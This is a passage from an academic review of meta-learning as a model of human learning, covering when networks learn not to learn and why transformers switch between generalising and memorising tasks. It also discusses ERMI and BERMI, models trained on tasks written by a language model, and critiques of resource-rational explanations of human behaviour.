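Meta-learning can even produce a network that does not learn within a task. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) worked out when this is the best outcome. Their agent has a lifetime of T choices between two slot machines. One machine always pays 0. The other has an average payoff μ, drawn for each lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Its individual payoffs vary around μ with standard deviation σ_l. A larger σ_p makes the tasks more varied, and a larger σ_l makes μ take longer to learn.

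Suppose the agent tries the uncertain machine n times and then stays with whichever machine looks better. Its expected total reward is

−n + (T − n) × g(n),

where g(n) is the average reward per choice after the trials. If σ_p and σ_l are both 1, two trials lead the agent to stay with the uncertain machine in about 11% of lifetimes, and g is about 0.044. Over the remaining 98 choices of a lifetime of 100, that adds up to 4.3, which is more than the 2 units the trials cost. In a lifetime of 10 it adds up to only 0.35. The table gives the best number of trials according to this formula.

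| σ_p | σ_l | Lifetime | Uncertain machine is better | Best number of trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | in 16% of lifetimes | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | in 16% of lifetimes | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | in 16% of lifetimes | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 100 | in 0.04% of lifetimes | 0 |

In the last row there is almost nothing to learn. In the second and third rows the agent would often benefit from knowing μ, but finding out costs more than it is worth. A fixed response can therefore be best either because the world hardly varies or because it varies in ways that take too long to learn. (The formula slightly undervalues learning, since it fixes n in advance and a better agent could give up after one terrible payoff.)

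Lange and Sprekeler then trained LSTM networks on many combinations of σ_p, σ_l and T. The networks fell into the same two groups as the formula's solutions, with a sharp boundary that moved as lifetimes got longer. Networks on one side explored and then settled on the better machine, while those on the other always chose the safe machine, even in tests where the uncertain one was better. All the networks had 48 hidden units, so capacity cannot explain why they behaved differently.

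Near the boundary, chance also affects whether a network learns. The researchers trained 1,000 networks on one combination where learning was slightly better than not learning. Some never tried the uncertain machine, while others learned. Far from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved similarly. A modeller who trains only one network could therefore mistake behaviour caused by its starting weights for the optimal strategy.

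A maze task with more than two possible strategies gave similar results. A small reward was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of five places, and a large one could be in any of eleven. Agents with short lifetimes repeatedly walked to the small reward, those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium one, and those with the longest lifetimes searched for the large one. Every network had 256 hidden units, but the activity of these units varied along more dimensions in the agents that explored more, so the tasks had determined how much of that capacity the agents used.

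An experimenter who sees people ignore feedback should therefore consider how long and noisy those people's usual tasks are before concluding that they lack the capacity to learn. The study of aliens guarded against this mistake, because its unpenalized networks went beyond the simple rules with the same ten trials per task.

### Storing the tasks or learning the general rule

Each lifetime in Lange and Sprekeler's study brought a new slot machine. If a modeller has only a limited collection of training tasks, a network can also do well by memorizing them. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of distinct regression problems used to train transformers. The networks had to solve each problem from examples in their input, which is the inner loop of meta-learning and is known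 among transformer researchers as *in-context learning*. When the number of training problems was below a threshold, the networks could not solve new ones and behaved like a Bayesian learner who believed that only the training problems existed. Above the threshold, they solved new problems too.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses rational analysis to explain this change. The study explains the network's behaviour and involves no people.

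Their simplest setting uses D urns, each with its own proportions of m types of ball. The researchers draw the proportions once, with all possible proportions equally likely, and then keep them fixed. Each training sequence consists of draws from one urn, with each ball put back afterwards, and the network predicts the next ball. Two Bayesian learners are natural benchmarks:

- The *memorising predictor* has a prior over the D urns in the training set. It works out which urn the balls probably came from and averages the urns' proportions accordingly.
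- The *generalising predictor* has a prior over the source of the urns, which here means all possible proportions. It never needs to know which urns were in the training set.

If the sequence so far contains nⱼ balls of each type j, the memorising predictor gives type i the probability

Σ over urns d of P(urn d | balls so far) × (proportion of type i in urn d),

where P(urn d | balls so far) is proportional to the product, over all types j, of (proportion of type j in urn d) raised to the power nⱼ. The generalising predictor's probability after t draws is simply

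(nᵢ + 1) / (t + m).

With two types of ball, this is the formula for the coin of unknown bias. (The appendix by Wurgaft and colleagues leaves out the m, without which the probabilities would add up to more than one.)

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%. The table shows each predictor's probability that the next ball is red.

| Balls seen | Memorising | Generalising |
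| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 red | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 3 red | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If the balls come from the 90% urn, the memorising predictor identifies it faster. The last row shows what a new urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls might produce. The memorising predictor then assigns a probability close to 1 to the 20% urn, and no number of further draws like these will change that.

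The same definitions apply to any collection of tasks. If f_w is the prediction for a task with parameters w, both predictors average f_w over the posterior for w. The memorising predictor sums over the D training tasks, and the generalising predictor integrates over the distribution those tasks came from. Wurgaft and colleagues tested two more settings.

| Setting | What the network predicts | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
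| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urns | The next ball | Identifies the urn | Counts the balls |
| Linear regression | A number, from earlier input-output pairs | Averages the stored regression weights | Estimates new weights by ridge regression |
| Classification | The label of a noisy item that also appears earlier in the sequence | Recalls the label from training | Copies the label of the most similar earlier item |

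In each setting they trained transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and compared the networks' predictions with those of both predictors throughout training. With few tasks the networks soon behaved like the memorising predictor, and with many tasks they behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number they first generalised and later switched to memorising, at which point they got worse at new tasks.

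Memorising species would not have helped the insect network, because its training simulation generated a new species every time. But a network trained on a database of fifty species might learn to recognise those fifty and then treat every new species as one of them.

### Trading loss against complexity

The memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks, so it is puzzling that networks ever generalise first. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by treating training as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. The log-odds of memorising (M) over generalising (G) are

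ln[P(M | training data) / P(G | training data)] = ln[P(training data | M) / P(training data | G)] + ln[P(M) / P(G)].

The last term represents a preference for simple predictors. If K is the number of bits in the shortest program for a predictor, its prior probability is proportional to 2 to the power of −Kᵇ. The exponent b is included because a program's length may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a transformer to implement. K cannot be computed, so the researchers estimated it by compressing the code for each predictor, along with any stored tables, and taking the size of the smallest file they could get. Each additional urn lengthens the memorising predictor's file but not the generalising predictor's.

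The other term measures the evidence. If L_G and L_M are the average losses of the two predictors on the training tasks, each sequence adds about L_G − L_M to the log-odds of memorising for a learner that uses the data fully. Networks use data less efficiently. Their loss typically falls with the number of training steps N along a power curve, A/Nᵅ, and the sum of 1/nᵅ over N steps grows roughly in proportion to N to the power 1 − α. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore take the effective number of sequences to be γN^(1−α), which gives

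log-odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_Mᵇ − K_Gᵇ).

Early in training, the second term dominates and the network generalises. The first term grows with N, so the network eventually memorises, as long as memorising still has the lower loss.

If α is 0.5, γ(L_G − L_M) is 1 and the complexity term is 100, the two terms are equal after 100² = 10,000 steps. At 9,216 steps the log-odds are −4, so the probability of memorising is 2%, and by 10,816 steps it is 98%. Doubling the complexity term delays the switch to 40,000 steps. Adding urns also reduces the advantage of memorising, because a large enough collection of urns covers nearly all possible proportions and the two predictors make increasingly similar predictions. If that advantage halves while the complexity term doubles, the switch comes at 160,000 steps.

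The model predicts by averaging the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these probabilities. It has three free parameters, α, b and γ. For each type of network and task, the researchers fitted them to 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks and kept the rest for testing. They made 72 such fits, each covering 11 training runs. On average, the model explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions in regression, matched 92% of them in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them for urns. Fitting a separate weight at every point would often have taken more than 900 parameters instead of three.

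### Longer training and wider networks

The formula implies that the delay before memorising can grow faster than the number of tasks, and it did in the urn experiments. To observe the switch to memorising, the researchers trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. The switch came even later than predicted in both cases.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute a claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to the generalising solution. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both predictors but approached the memorising one faster. Wurgaft and colleagues suspect that these networks would eventually switch too, although they might never do so if the two predictors were similar enough.

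Widening the feed-forward layers of the urn networks made them memorise more. In the model, wider networks had a lower exponent b, which means they behaved as if complexity were penalised less. The narrow networks probably had room to store moderate numbers of urns, since storing 256 urns with eight types of ball takes 1,792 numbers and even the narrowest network had about 20,000 weights. Width may matter because it affects how easily training finds the memorising solution.

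### Data, speed and capacity in the theory of 2026

More recent work separates several reasons for the switch that a single complexity term combines. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, analysed the urns without any fitted parameters. Each urn has m − 1 independent proportions, so a memorising learner has to estimate D(m − 1) numbers. With N training sequences of T draws each, even the best possible learner has an average excess loss of about

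D(m − 1) / (2NT) nats per draw

compared with one that knows the urns. For 512 urns, 32 types of ball and 128 draws per sequence, the number of draws equals the number of quantities to estimate at roughly 128 sequences. With ten times as many, the excess loss is still about 0.05 nats. The generalising rule requires a network to learn only about m² numbers, however many urns there are. If there are enough urns, a network therefore has enough data for the general rule long before it has enough to learn the urns. One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely.

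Cagnetta and Christensen also object to the word "memorising" and prefer "specialised", because the network stores the urns and not the sequences it was trained on. Their objection is fair, since such a network does generalise to new sequences from familiar urns.

In their theory, the data required grow in proportion to the number of urns, but the training time that Wurgaft and colleagues measured grew faster. Their theory's study varied the size of a fixed training set, while Wurgaft and colleagues varied the number of training steps, with new sequences at every step. Still, the comparison suggests that part of the delay comes from how networks train and not from a shortage of evidence.

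Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this part directly. Their tasks were chains of ten states in which the next state depends on the current one, and they found two thresholds:

| Number of training chains | Behaviour of the network |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 94 | Memorises without first learning the full general rule |
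| From about 94 to about 7,000 | Learns the full general rule, then memorises |
| Above about 7,000 | Keeps generalising |

The lower threshold depends on which part of the network forms first. When the researchers slowed the learning of the generalising part alone, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold, which they extrapolated from shorter training, seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified network, the upper threshold rose steeply with the number of values available to represent the current task, and fell by a factor of ten when they removed one layer from the part that turns this representation into predictions.

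Only the upper threshold, then, reflects the network's capacity. Between the two thresholds, a network that generalises could memorise the training tasks but has not yet done so. A modeller who stopped training at that point might attribute the network's simple behaviour to its limited size, even though more training would have removed that behaviour.

The basic effect also appears in a network much simpler than a full transformer. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) derives the whole course of training for such a network as it learns regression with ten inputs. With 10 training tasks, the network's error on those tasks fell almost to zero while its error on new tasks rose. With 100 training tasks, its error on new tasks fell steadily.

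Counting tasks is only one way to measure variety. A network trained on a thousand urns with nearly the same proportions would learn little about other urns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) uses a different measure and finds a similar change from specialised to general solutions. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines variety by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy. In its analysis, variety speeds up training because the network first learns what the tasks share, and can also let the network solve tasks that could not have appeared in training.

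### Whether the networks learn rationally

Wurgaft and colleagues cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a preference for simplicity and inefficient use of data. Their model is clearly a good summary of when networks generalise and when they memorise, but it is less clear that the networks' behaviour is rational.

The assumed constraints are partly inferred from the behaviour they are meant to explain. With the standard simplicity prior, where b is 1, the model penalises complexity far too heavily, and without α it memorises too quickly. Both were left as free parameters to correct this, and b also changed with the width of the network. The measure of complexity failed in three of the classification conditions, where the networks strongly preferred to memorise even though the compressed programs were about equally long. The researchers multiplied the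 length of the generalising program by five to restore the fit. As with the cost of a sample, a free choice of what counts as simple can make many preferences look reasonable.

Some of the networks' behaviour also depends on details that should not matter to a rational learner. With a constant step size, networks often stopped moving toward the memorising predictor before they reached it, even though it had the lower loss. Gradually reducing the step size could fix this, but in regression it worked after 500 warm-up steps and failed after 5,000. The experiment in which Gibson and colleagues slowed one part of the network is a more serious problem. The possible solutions, their losses and their program lengths stayed the same, but the network still learned a different solution. The model could fit the new result with new parameters, but the explanation would then be the speed of learning rather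 than a trade-off between loss and complexity.

A learner with unlimited computation could also switch from generalising to memorising. Cagnetta and Christensen's ideal learner knows how many urns there are but not what they contain. Before any training, its best prediction is exactly the generalising rule, and it moves toward the memorising predictor as it learns the urns' proportions. It does this without any additional preference for short programs. Generalising first and memorising later is therefore reasonable for any learner that starts out ignorant. This supports a rational explanation in general, but the switch by itself is not evidence of limited resources.

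The complexity term also differs from the penalty in bounded meta-learned inference, because nobody set a complexity penalty before training these transformers. Nor has anyone shown that their bias toward simplicity makes the best use of a limited resource. A resource-rational account of transformers would need a separate measurement of the resources that complexity requires, like the one Russek and colleagues made for time in chess. For example, researchers could measure how hard each predictor is for a particular network to learn before checking which one the network uses.

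## Training on realistic tasks, with and without a limit on capacity

Training tasks strongly influence how a network learns, so a modeller who wants to explain how people learn should choose tasks like those people meet in life. Most of the models described so far learned from tasks that researchers invented, such as the contests between aliens. There are too few real datasets to replace these invented tasks. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) found only 28 suitable problems in a standard collection, whereas meta-learning takes thousands. They therefore used a language model, a network trained to continue text, to write the tasks.

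The resulting learner is called *ecologically rational meta-learned inference* (ERMI). Its training doesn't penalise complexity, so modellers can use it to find out how much of human learning the environment explains before they assume any limit on capacity.

### Tasks written by a language model

The researchers used Claude 2, a model Anthropic released in 2023. They told it they were planning a psychology experiment and asked it to name three features and two categories for each of 250 tasks. One of its suggestions was to classify foods as healthy or unhealthy by their sodium, fat and protein. In a separate request, they asked for a list of examples with numerical values. One food on the list had 145 for sodium, 11 for fat and 20 for protein, and Claude 2 labelled it healthy. Another had more than twice as much sodium and fat, and Claude 2 labelled it unhealthy.

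The researchers collected between about 9,000 and 13,000 tasks for each number of features (three, four or six). Before training, they removed the names, rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, and decided at random which category to call 0 and which 1. The network can therefore learn only statistical patterns that the tasks share, such as how often one feature is enough to tell the categories apart, and not facts such as that salty food is unhealthy. They then trained transformers to predict each example's category from the earlier examples.

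They then compared the generated tasks with the 28 real datasets and with hand-made tasks, in which a random linear rule separates the categories.

| Property | Real | Generated | Hand-made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of a simple linear classifier | about 75% | about 75% | almost 100% |
| Correlation between features | 0.21 | 0.11 | none |
| Inequality of feature weights (Gini) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

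The generated tasks are more realistic than the hand-made ones. The KL divergence from the real distribution of correlations was 0.27 for generated tasks and 7.8 for hand-made ones. But the generated features were still only about half as correlated as the real ones, and the inequality of their weights was about midway between the hand-made and real values.

The real datasets are also a selected sample. According to Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues' slides for a talk on this work, the collection excludes problems that a single feature or a simple decision tree can solve. The simplest heuristics do best on these problems, and people may meet many of them.

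A stricter test is whether training on generated tasks helps a network with real ones. After 30 labelled examples from each of 23 real datasets, ERMI classified 71% of the remaining cases correctly. It did about 10% better than a same-sized network trained on the linear hand-made tasks, and 3.5% better than one trained on nonlinear ones. Only the training tasks differed, so the generated ones must contain useful information about real problems. However, Claude 2 may have been trained on these public datasets, which would make the test less independent.

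### Lines and curves

In 2025, Jagadish and colleagues extended the method to 15 experiments on three kinds of learning. In *function learning*, a person sees pairs of numbers, such as calorie intake and weight, and learns to predict one from the other. The researchers generated about 10,000 such tasks with 20 pairs each, fitted four types of curve to every task, and kept the one that fitted best after a penalty for extra parameters. About 75% of the relationships were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. Most of the lines sloped upward and had an intercept near zero.

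These percentages depend somewhat on the choice of curves. The quadratic curve had the form ax² + c, which can only turn at x = 0, so the procedure may have classified parabolas that turn elsewhere as another type.

After training, ERMI showed five patterns known from human experiments. It learned rising lines better than falling ones and faster than rising curves, had more trouble with relationships that change direction or repeat, and predicted better within the range it had seen than beyond it. It also reproduced an error that Kwantes and Neal found when they taught 14 people the line y = 2.2x + 30 from examples in the middle of its range. Outside the range of those examples, both the people and ERMI guessed too low, as if the line should pass closer to zero.

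The main quantitative test used drawings by 177 people, who had each sketched the curve they thought lay behind the points in 24 scatter plots. The comparison network was trained on the hand-made prior described earlier, in which 98.8% of relationships are linear. The table gives the average squared difference between each network's curves and people's, with the curves measured on a scale from −1 to 1.

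| Part of the curve | ERMI | Hand-made prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within the range of the points | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Beyond the range of the points | 0.022 | 0.042 |

Taking square roots gives ERMI a typical error of about 0.13 within the range and 0.15 beyond it, compared with 0.16 and 0.21 for the competing model. This is the cleanest result in the study because Jagadish and colleagues didn't fit any parameter to people's answers.

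It is less clear that ERMI did better because its training tasks were realistic. The scatter plots came from linear, quadratic and cubic functions, and the rival model assigned almost all its prior probability to straight lines. A network trained on any reasonably broad mixture of curves might have matched people as well as ERMI did, but the study did not include one trained on a hand-made mixture of similar breadth. Training also used each generated task about 1,600 times, so ERMI may have partly specialised in those tasks, like the transformers trained on too few urns.

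### Six ways to sort eight objects

The best-known test of category learning is a 1961 experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. Eight objects differ in shape, size and colour, and in each of six types of problem the learner has to find out which four belong to each category. The table shows the average error rates of people in a 1994 replication, of ERMI, and of a network trained on the linear hand-made tasks.

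| Type | What determines the category | People | ERMI | Hand-made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One feature, such as colour | 2.0% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 | Two features combined, such as black triangles and white squares against the rest | 5.7% | 8.9% | 40.9% |
| 3 | One feature, with exceptions | 10.2% | 8.6% | 24.0% |
| 4 | One feature, with exceptions | 11.2% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| 5 | One feature, with exceptions | 12.1% | 8.9% | 28.8% |
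| 6 | All three features, so that each object has to be memorised | 20.5% | 11.7% | 42.0% |

ERMI is much closer to people than the other network is. Jagadish and colleagues state that the order of difficulty is the same for ERMI as for people, but this doesn't match their figures. People find type 2 the second easiest, while ERMI makes slightly more errors on it than on any type except 6. ERMI's error rates for types 2 to 5 are all within 0.7 percentage points of each other, so these types are about equally difficult for it.

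ERMI also makes more errors than people on type 1 and far fewer on type 6. The researchers had already set its choice noise to the level that best matched people's learning curves. More noise would bring its error rate closer to people's on type 6 but further from theirs on type 1, so noise cannot explain the difference.

ERMI also learns too fast. The curves that Jagadish and colleagues fitted in 2024 imply that each block of 16 trials removed about 71% of the remaining error that ERMI would eventually eliminate, compared with 36% for people.

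A second experiment, by Smith and Minda, shows how people's strategies change with practice. Participants sorted 14 six-letter nonsense words into two categories. Each category had a *prototype*, five words that differed from it by one letter, and one exception that differed by one letter from the *other* prototype. A learner who compares each word only with the two prototypes will always get the exceptions wrong, but one who compares it with all the remembered words, or *exemplars*, can get them right. The prototype strategy described people better for the first five blocks of 56 trials each, and the exemplar strategy did after that. ERMI also moved toward the exemplar strategy, which already described it better from the second block. The network trained on linear tasks showed no clear change.

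In a third experiment, people learned to classify nine drawings of rockets and then saw seven new ones. ERMI matched the majority of people on six of the seven and was at chance on the other. It reached this pattern after two blocks, while people needed at least 16.

The researchers compared models of individual choices by estimating the proportion of people that each model describes best. In a replication of Shepard's experiment with 96 adults, the estimates were 43% for ERMI and 41% for Anderson's model of categorisation, each with a standard error of 5 points, so the two are practically tied. In a replication of Smith and Minda's experiment with 60 people, the estimates were 32% for ERMI, 24% for an exemplar model and 20% for a model that uses simple rules.

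ERMI owes some of this success to having only one fitted parameter, the choice noise. In the replication of Shepard's experiment, the exemplar model predicted people's choices better until the comparison penalised it for its additional parameters. That penalty is reasonable, since ERMI's expectations come from training and cannot be adjusted to each person. But at the average noise level fitted to Smith and Minda's task, an ERMI network that assigns 99% probability to a category chooses it only about 60% of the time. The fitted noise therefore largely determines how often the model makes mistakes, although the realistic tasks may explain which category people favour.

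Training on realistic tasks is not the only way to explain these data. In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) derive a different rational model that accounts for Smith and Minda's findings, among others, at least as well as several established models.

### Everyday expectations about aliens

For decision-making, Jagadish and colleagues returned to the contests between aliens. They had Claude 2 write about 7,000 tasks for each of the three environments. They asked for features in order of importance in one, features where higher values are better in another, and neither in the third. They then trained a separate ERMI network on each set and measured how unequal its feature weights were after ten trials.

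The Gini coefficients were 0.34 with a known ranking, 0.07 with known directions and 0.18 with neither. Jagadish and colleagues interpret these as reliance on one feature, equal weighting and a weighted combination, which are the strategies people used. The 0.07 is convincing evidence of equal weighting, but 0.34 is too low to be convincing evidence of reliance on one feature. The highest possible coefficient is 0.75, and the penalized network of Binz and colleagues came close to it. In the ranked environment of that study, the features' average weights have a coefficient of 0.31, so a learner who gave every feature its average weight would look almost as selective as ERMI.

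Most of the students who knew the ranking relied on one feature, so this may be a case where realistic tasks are not enough without a limit on storage. But the generated tasks were not a strong test, because Claude 2 followed the instruction about ranking only loosely. The first feature was the best predictor in 52% of the tasks generated with that instruction and in 44% of those generated without it. Tasks that followed the ranking more closely might have produced a more selective network.

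The researchers compared models of people's choices only for the two experiments in which participants knew neither the ranking nor the directions. ERMI was the best model for an estimated 73% of people when tasks had two features and 63% when they had four. It did better than a network trained on the distribution that generated the experiments' tasks, even though that network was better adapted to the laboratory. A possible reason is that 79% of the features in ERMI's training tasks had a positive effect, even without an instruction to make them positive, whereas positive and negative effects were equally likely in the experiments. People may also have expected high numbers to be good, as they often are in everyday life.

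The comparison left out the bounded network of Binz and colleagues, which had best described most people in the two-feature experiment. So we don't know whether realistic tasks or a limit on storage explains these choices better.

### ERMI with limited capacity

In 2024 the researchers suggested that limited computational resources could partly explain why people learn more slowly than ERMI. Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Bounded Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference Explains Human Category Learning* with a model called BERMI. Like ERMI, BERMI learns from generated tasks, but its capacity is limited. It therefore combines both blades of Simon's scissors, the structure of the environment and the computational limits of the learner.

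BERMI explained people's choices better than eight other models in two category-learning experiments, and it reproduced the difficulty of the problems and the speed of learning much better than they did. The eight probably include ERMI, since it and its seven rivals from the 2024 paper add up to eight. Difficulty and speed are the two things ERMI gets wrong, so the result gives some support to the idea that people's capacity is limited.

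Jagadish and colleagues published BERMI as a one-page abstract, which gives neither the method they used to limit capacity nor the size of the improvement over ERMI. The method matters for interpreting the result, because a penalty on description length limits only storage, while removing hidden units also limits computation. Binz, one of the researchers, had used a description-length penalty in earlier work, but BERMI may limit capacity differently.

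A capacity limit that made only complicated rules harder to learn would raise ERMI's errors on type 6 but not on type 1. But training on tasks with a larger share of simple rules might have a similar effect. A modeller therefore has to be fairly sure that the training tasks are right before attributing the improvement to capacity.

### The world or human descriptions of it

Claude 2 generated the numbers in the tasks, so they are not measurements. It was trained on text written by people, who may describe the world as simpler or more orderly than it is. If the tasks contain human beliefs, ERMI might resemble people because it learned those beliefs, even if the beliefs don't reflect the environment.

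The prompts add to this worry. They presented every request as part of a psychology experiment and asked for targets that were "predictable from the feature values". Psychologists have used many rising straight lines in function-learning experiments, which a language model may imitate. Asking for the same data without mentioning psychology would be one way to check this.

There is some direct evidence that language models share human expectations. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict how long a man of a given age would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again, repeating this for 12 rounds. If the model's answers are random draws from a Bayesian posterior, a long enough chain produces samples from its prior. Psychologists have used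 the same method with people. GPT-4's priors resembled human ones for lifespans, baking times, causes and several other things, though the researchers could compare the priors for causes and coins only by eye.

When people's expectations are accurate, this resemblance cannot show whether a model has learned about people or about the world. Coins are a better test because nearly all real coins are close to fair. Zhu and Griffiths showed GPT-4 the results of ten tosses, asked how often the coin would land heads in future, and used its answer to generate the next ten tosses. The answers drifted toward coins that almost always or almost never land heads, as they do in experiments with people. At first sight, GPT-4 seems to share people's mistaken expectations about coins.

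But this depends on how GPT-4 chooses its answers. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines the coin study and distinguishes models that answer randomly from models that answer deterministically. Suppose a model has no prior and always reports the proportion of heads it has just seen. Once all ten tosses in a round come out the same, its answer is 0 or 1 and can never change. Starting from a fair coin, more than half of the chains would get stuck within 12 rounds. So the drift toward extreme coins is good evidence of a prior only if GPT-4's answers are random draws from a posterior.

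The choice of language model also matters. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 often drew feature values from a uniform distribution and separated the categories with simple rules, such as whether two features add up to more than the third. The statistics of its tasks resembled those of the hand-made ones, so the researchers used Claude 2 instead. A later model, Llama 3.1, produced decision-making tasks as good as Claude 2's, but the differences between models mean that "realistic" tasks still need to be checked against the real world. The researchers also found that the generated data had a Western and particularly American slant, so ERMI may be less suitable for explaining the behavior of people elsewhere.

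A more decisive check would be to take relationships that many people are known to get wrong and compare generated data with both actual measurements and people's beliefs. Researchers could also record the problems people meet during a day, much as Anderson and Schooler counted words in headlines.

### How much the environment explains without a limit

Jagadish and colleagues found that replacing hand-made tasks with generated ones often makes an unlimited network behave much more like people, but people still learn more slowly, and some problems are much harder for them than for the network. These results support a more modest claim than the paper's conclusion that adaptation to realistic tasks is "sufficient to account for much of human cognition". The results also don't give a percentage for the environment's contribution, because most of the model comparisons estimate how many people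 each model describes best, and a model can be the best one for most people and still predict their choices badly.

To separate the environment from the limit, a modeller would need four networks:

| Training tasks | No limit | Limited capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-made | Meta-learned inference | Bounded meta-learned inference |
| Generated | ERMI | BERMI |

None of these studies reports results for all four combinations of task type (hand-made or realistic) and capacity (limited or unlimited) on the same human data. Without all four, the share of the improvement credited to each change may depend on which change the modeller makes first. Suppose the prediction error is 100 for the unlimited network with hand-made tasks, 80 after either change alone, and 75 after both. A modeller who introduces realistic tasks first will credit them with 20 points and the limit with 5. Starting with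 the limit reverses these figures.

In *A Topological Learning-Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis as a Methodological Strategy*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) supports starting without a limit because models that assume more rationality are easier to refute. On this view, a modeller should begin with ERMI and use its errors to find out what limits people have. This only works if the training tasks are realistic, and the tasks may already reflect some of those limits. Jagadish and colleagues point out that the people whose writing trained the language model had limited resources. If people mostly write about relationships simple enough for them to notice, a network trained on those relationships will have learned some effects of limited capacity before the modeller adds any limit.

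## What a good fit shows about limited resources

When a network with limited capacity predicts people's choices better than its rivals do, it is tempting to conclude that people have limited resources and use them well. That conclusion needs four premises in addition to the fit:

1. People bear the cost that the model assumes.
2. People expect the kinds of task on which the modeller trained the network.
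3. No other learner would do better on those tasks at the same cost.
4. No model without the cost predicts the same choices.

A model's good fit is not evidence of a limit if people do not face the resource constraint it assumes, or if a model without that constraint fits just as well. The fit may still be evidence of a limit if people expect different tasks from those the model assumes, or if another learner would do better with the same resources, but then it does not show that people use their resources well.

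### Whether people bear the assumed cost

Critics of Lieder and Griffiths object that their method is too flexible to establish that people are resource-rational. In most laboratory tasks, a modeller who keeps trying different assumptions about people's limited resources will eventually find one that makes behaviour look close to optimal. Suppose someone turns down a 90% chance of $10 and takes a certain $8 instead. A modeller can explain this as the best choice for someone who wants the highest average winnings but treats 90% as 75%, which makes the gamble seem worth only $7.50. The modeller can also explain it as a mistake by someone with the same goal who understands the 90% correctly, since the gamble is worth $9 on average.

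These critics accept the method as a way of generating hypotheses, but they object that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes describe people's decision mechanisms as surprisingly resource-rational. To support that claim, a modeller would have to measure each person's limits in advance and leave nothing to adjust afterwards. Laboratory tasks are also much simpler than everyday ones, so people might do well in the laboratory and badly elsewhere. Lieder and Griffiths respond that the method is useful even if people are only roughly resource-rational.

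Measuring the cost independently largely answers the worry about flexibility. Russek and colleagues measured the cost of time in chess from how often players went on to win, not from how long they thought. The method can also show that people fall short of the resource-rational standard, as it did in Lieder and colleagues' study of gambles. It is much harder to see how to measure the number of bits a person can spare for a learning algorithm. In *The meta-learning toolkit needs stronger constraints*, a commentary on the article by Binz and colleagues, Grant (2024) recommends looking for evidence beyond choices and being ready to reject a model that conflicts with neural recordings or cannot explain how people solve realistic tasks.

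Even if people's computation is limited, a modeller may be wrong about which part of the task uses it. In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Davis objects on these grounds to models that assume each sample takes a fixed amount of computation, because drawing independent samples from the right distribution often takes as much computation as exact inference.

### Whether people expect the training tasks

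Binz and colleagues argued that the hand-made prior in a Bayesian model of function learning is hard to justify. Calderan and Visalli (2024), in *Challenges of meta-learning and rational analysis in large worlds*, ask why a network's training data should be any easier to justify. The modeller must still choose the tasks, the training procedure, the starting weights and any limit on capacity, and these choices affect what the network expects, much as a prior does. Calderan and Visalli add that a network is suited only to a "small world" if the modeller has to retrain it whenever the environment changes.

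The best reply to this objection is that a modeller can sometimes collect tasks, but usually has to rely on judgment to choose a prior. The modeller can also check collected or generated tasks, as Jagadish and colleagues did when they tested ERMI on real classification problems. But this reply works only where a reasonable sample of tasks exists. Binz and Schulz had to invent the training tasks for their simulation of the Iowa Gambling Task, so the objection applies in full there.

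An unusual environment and a limited capacity can produce similar behaviour. Children, for example, tend to choose more erratically than adults in tasks that reward them for picking the best option. They may have adapted to environments where exploring is useful, or they may lack the capacity to do better. Nussenbaum and Hartley (2024), in *Meta-learned models as tools to test theories of cognitive development*, propose varying a network's training tasks and its capacity separately and comparing the results with people of different ages. Binz and Schulz's simulations partly support each explanation. Noisier rewards in training brought the networks' exploration closer to people's, and a greater description length reproduced a change that occurs during adolescence. However, Nussenbaum and Hartley doubt that the two explanations are alternatives. Meeting more varied problems may lead a growing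 child to develop a more complex learning algorithm, so experience and capacity may increase together.

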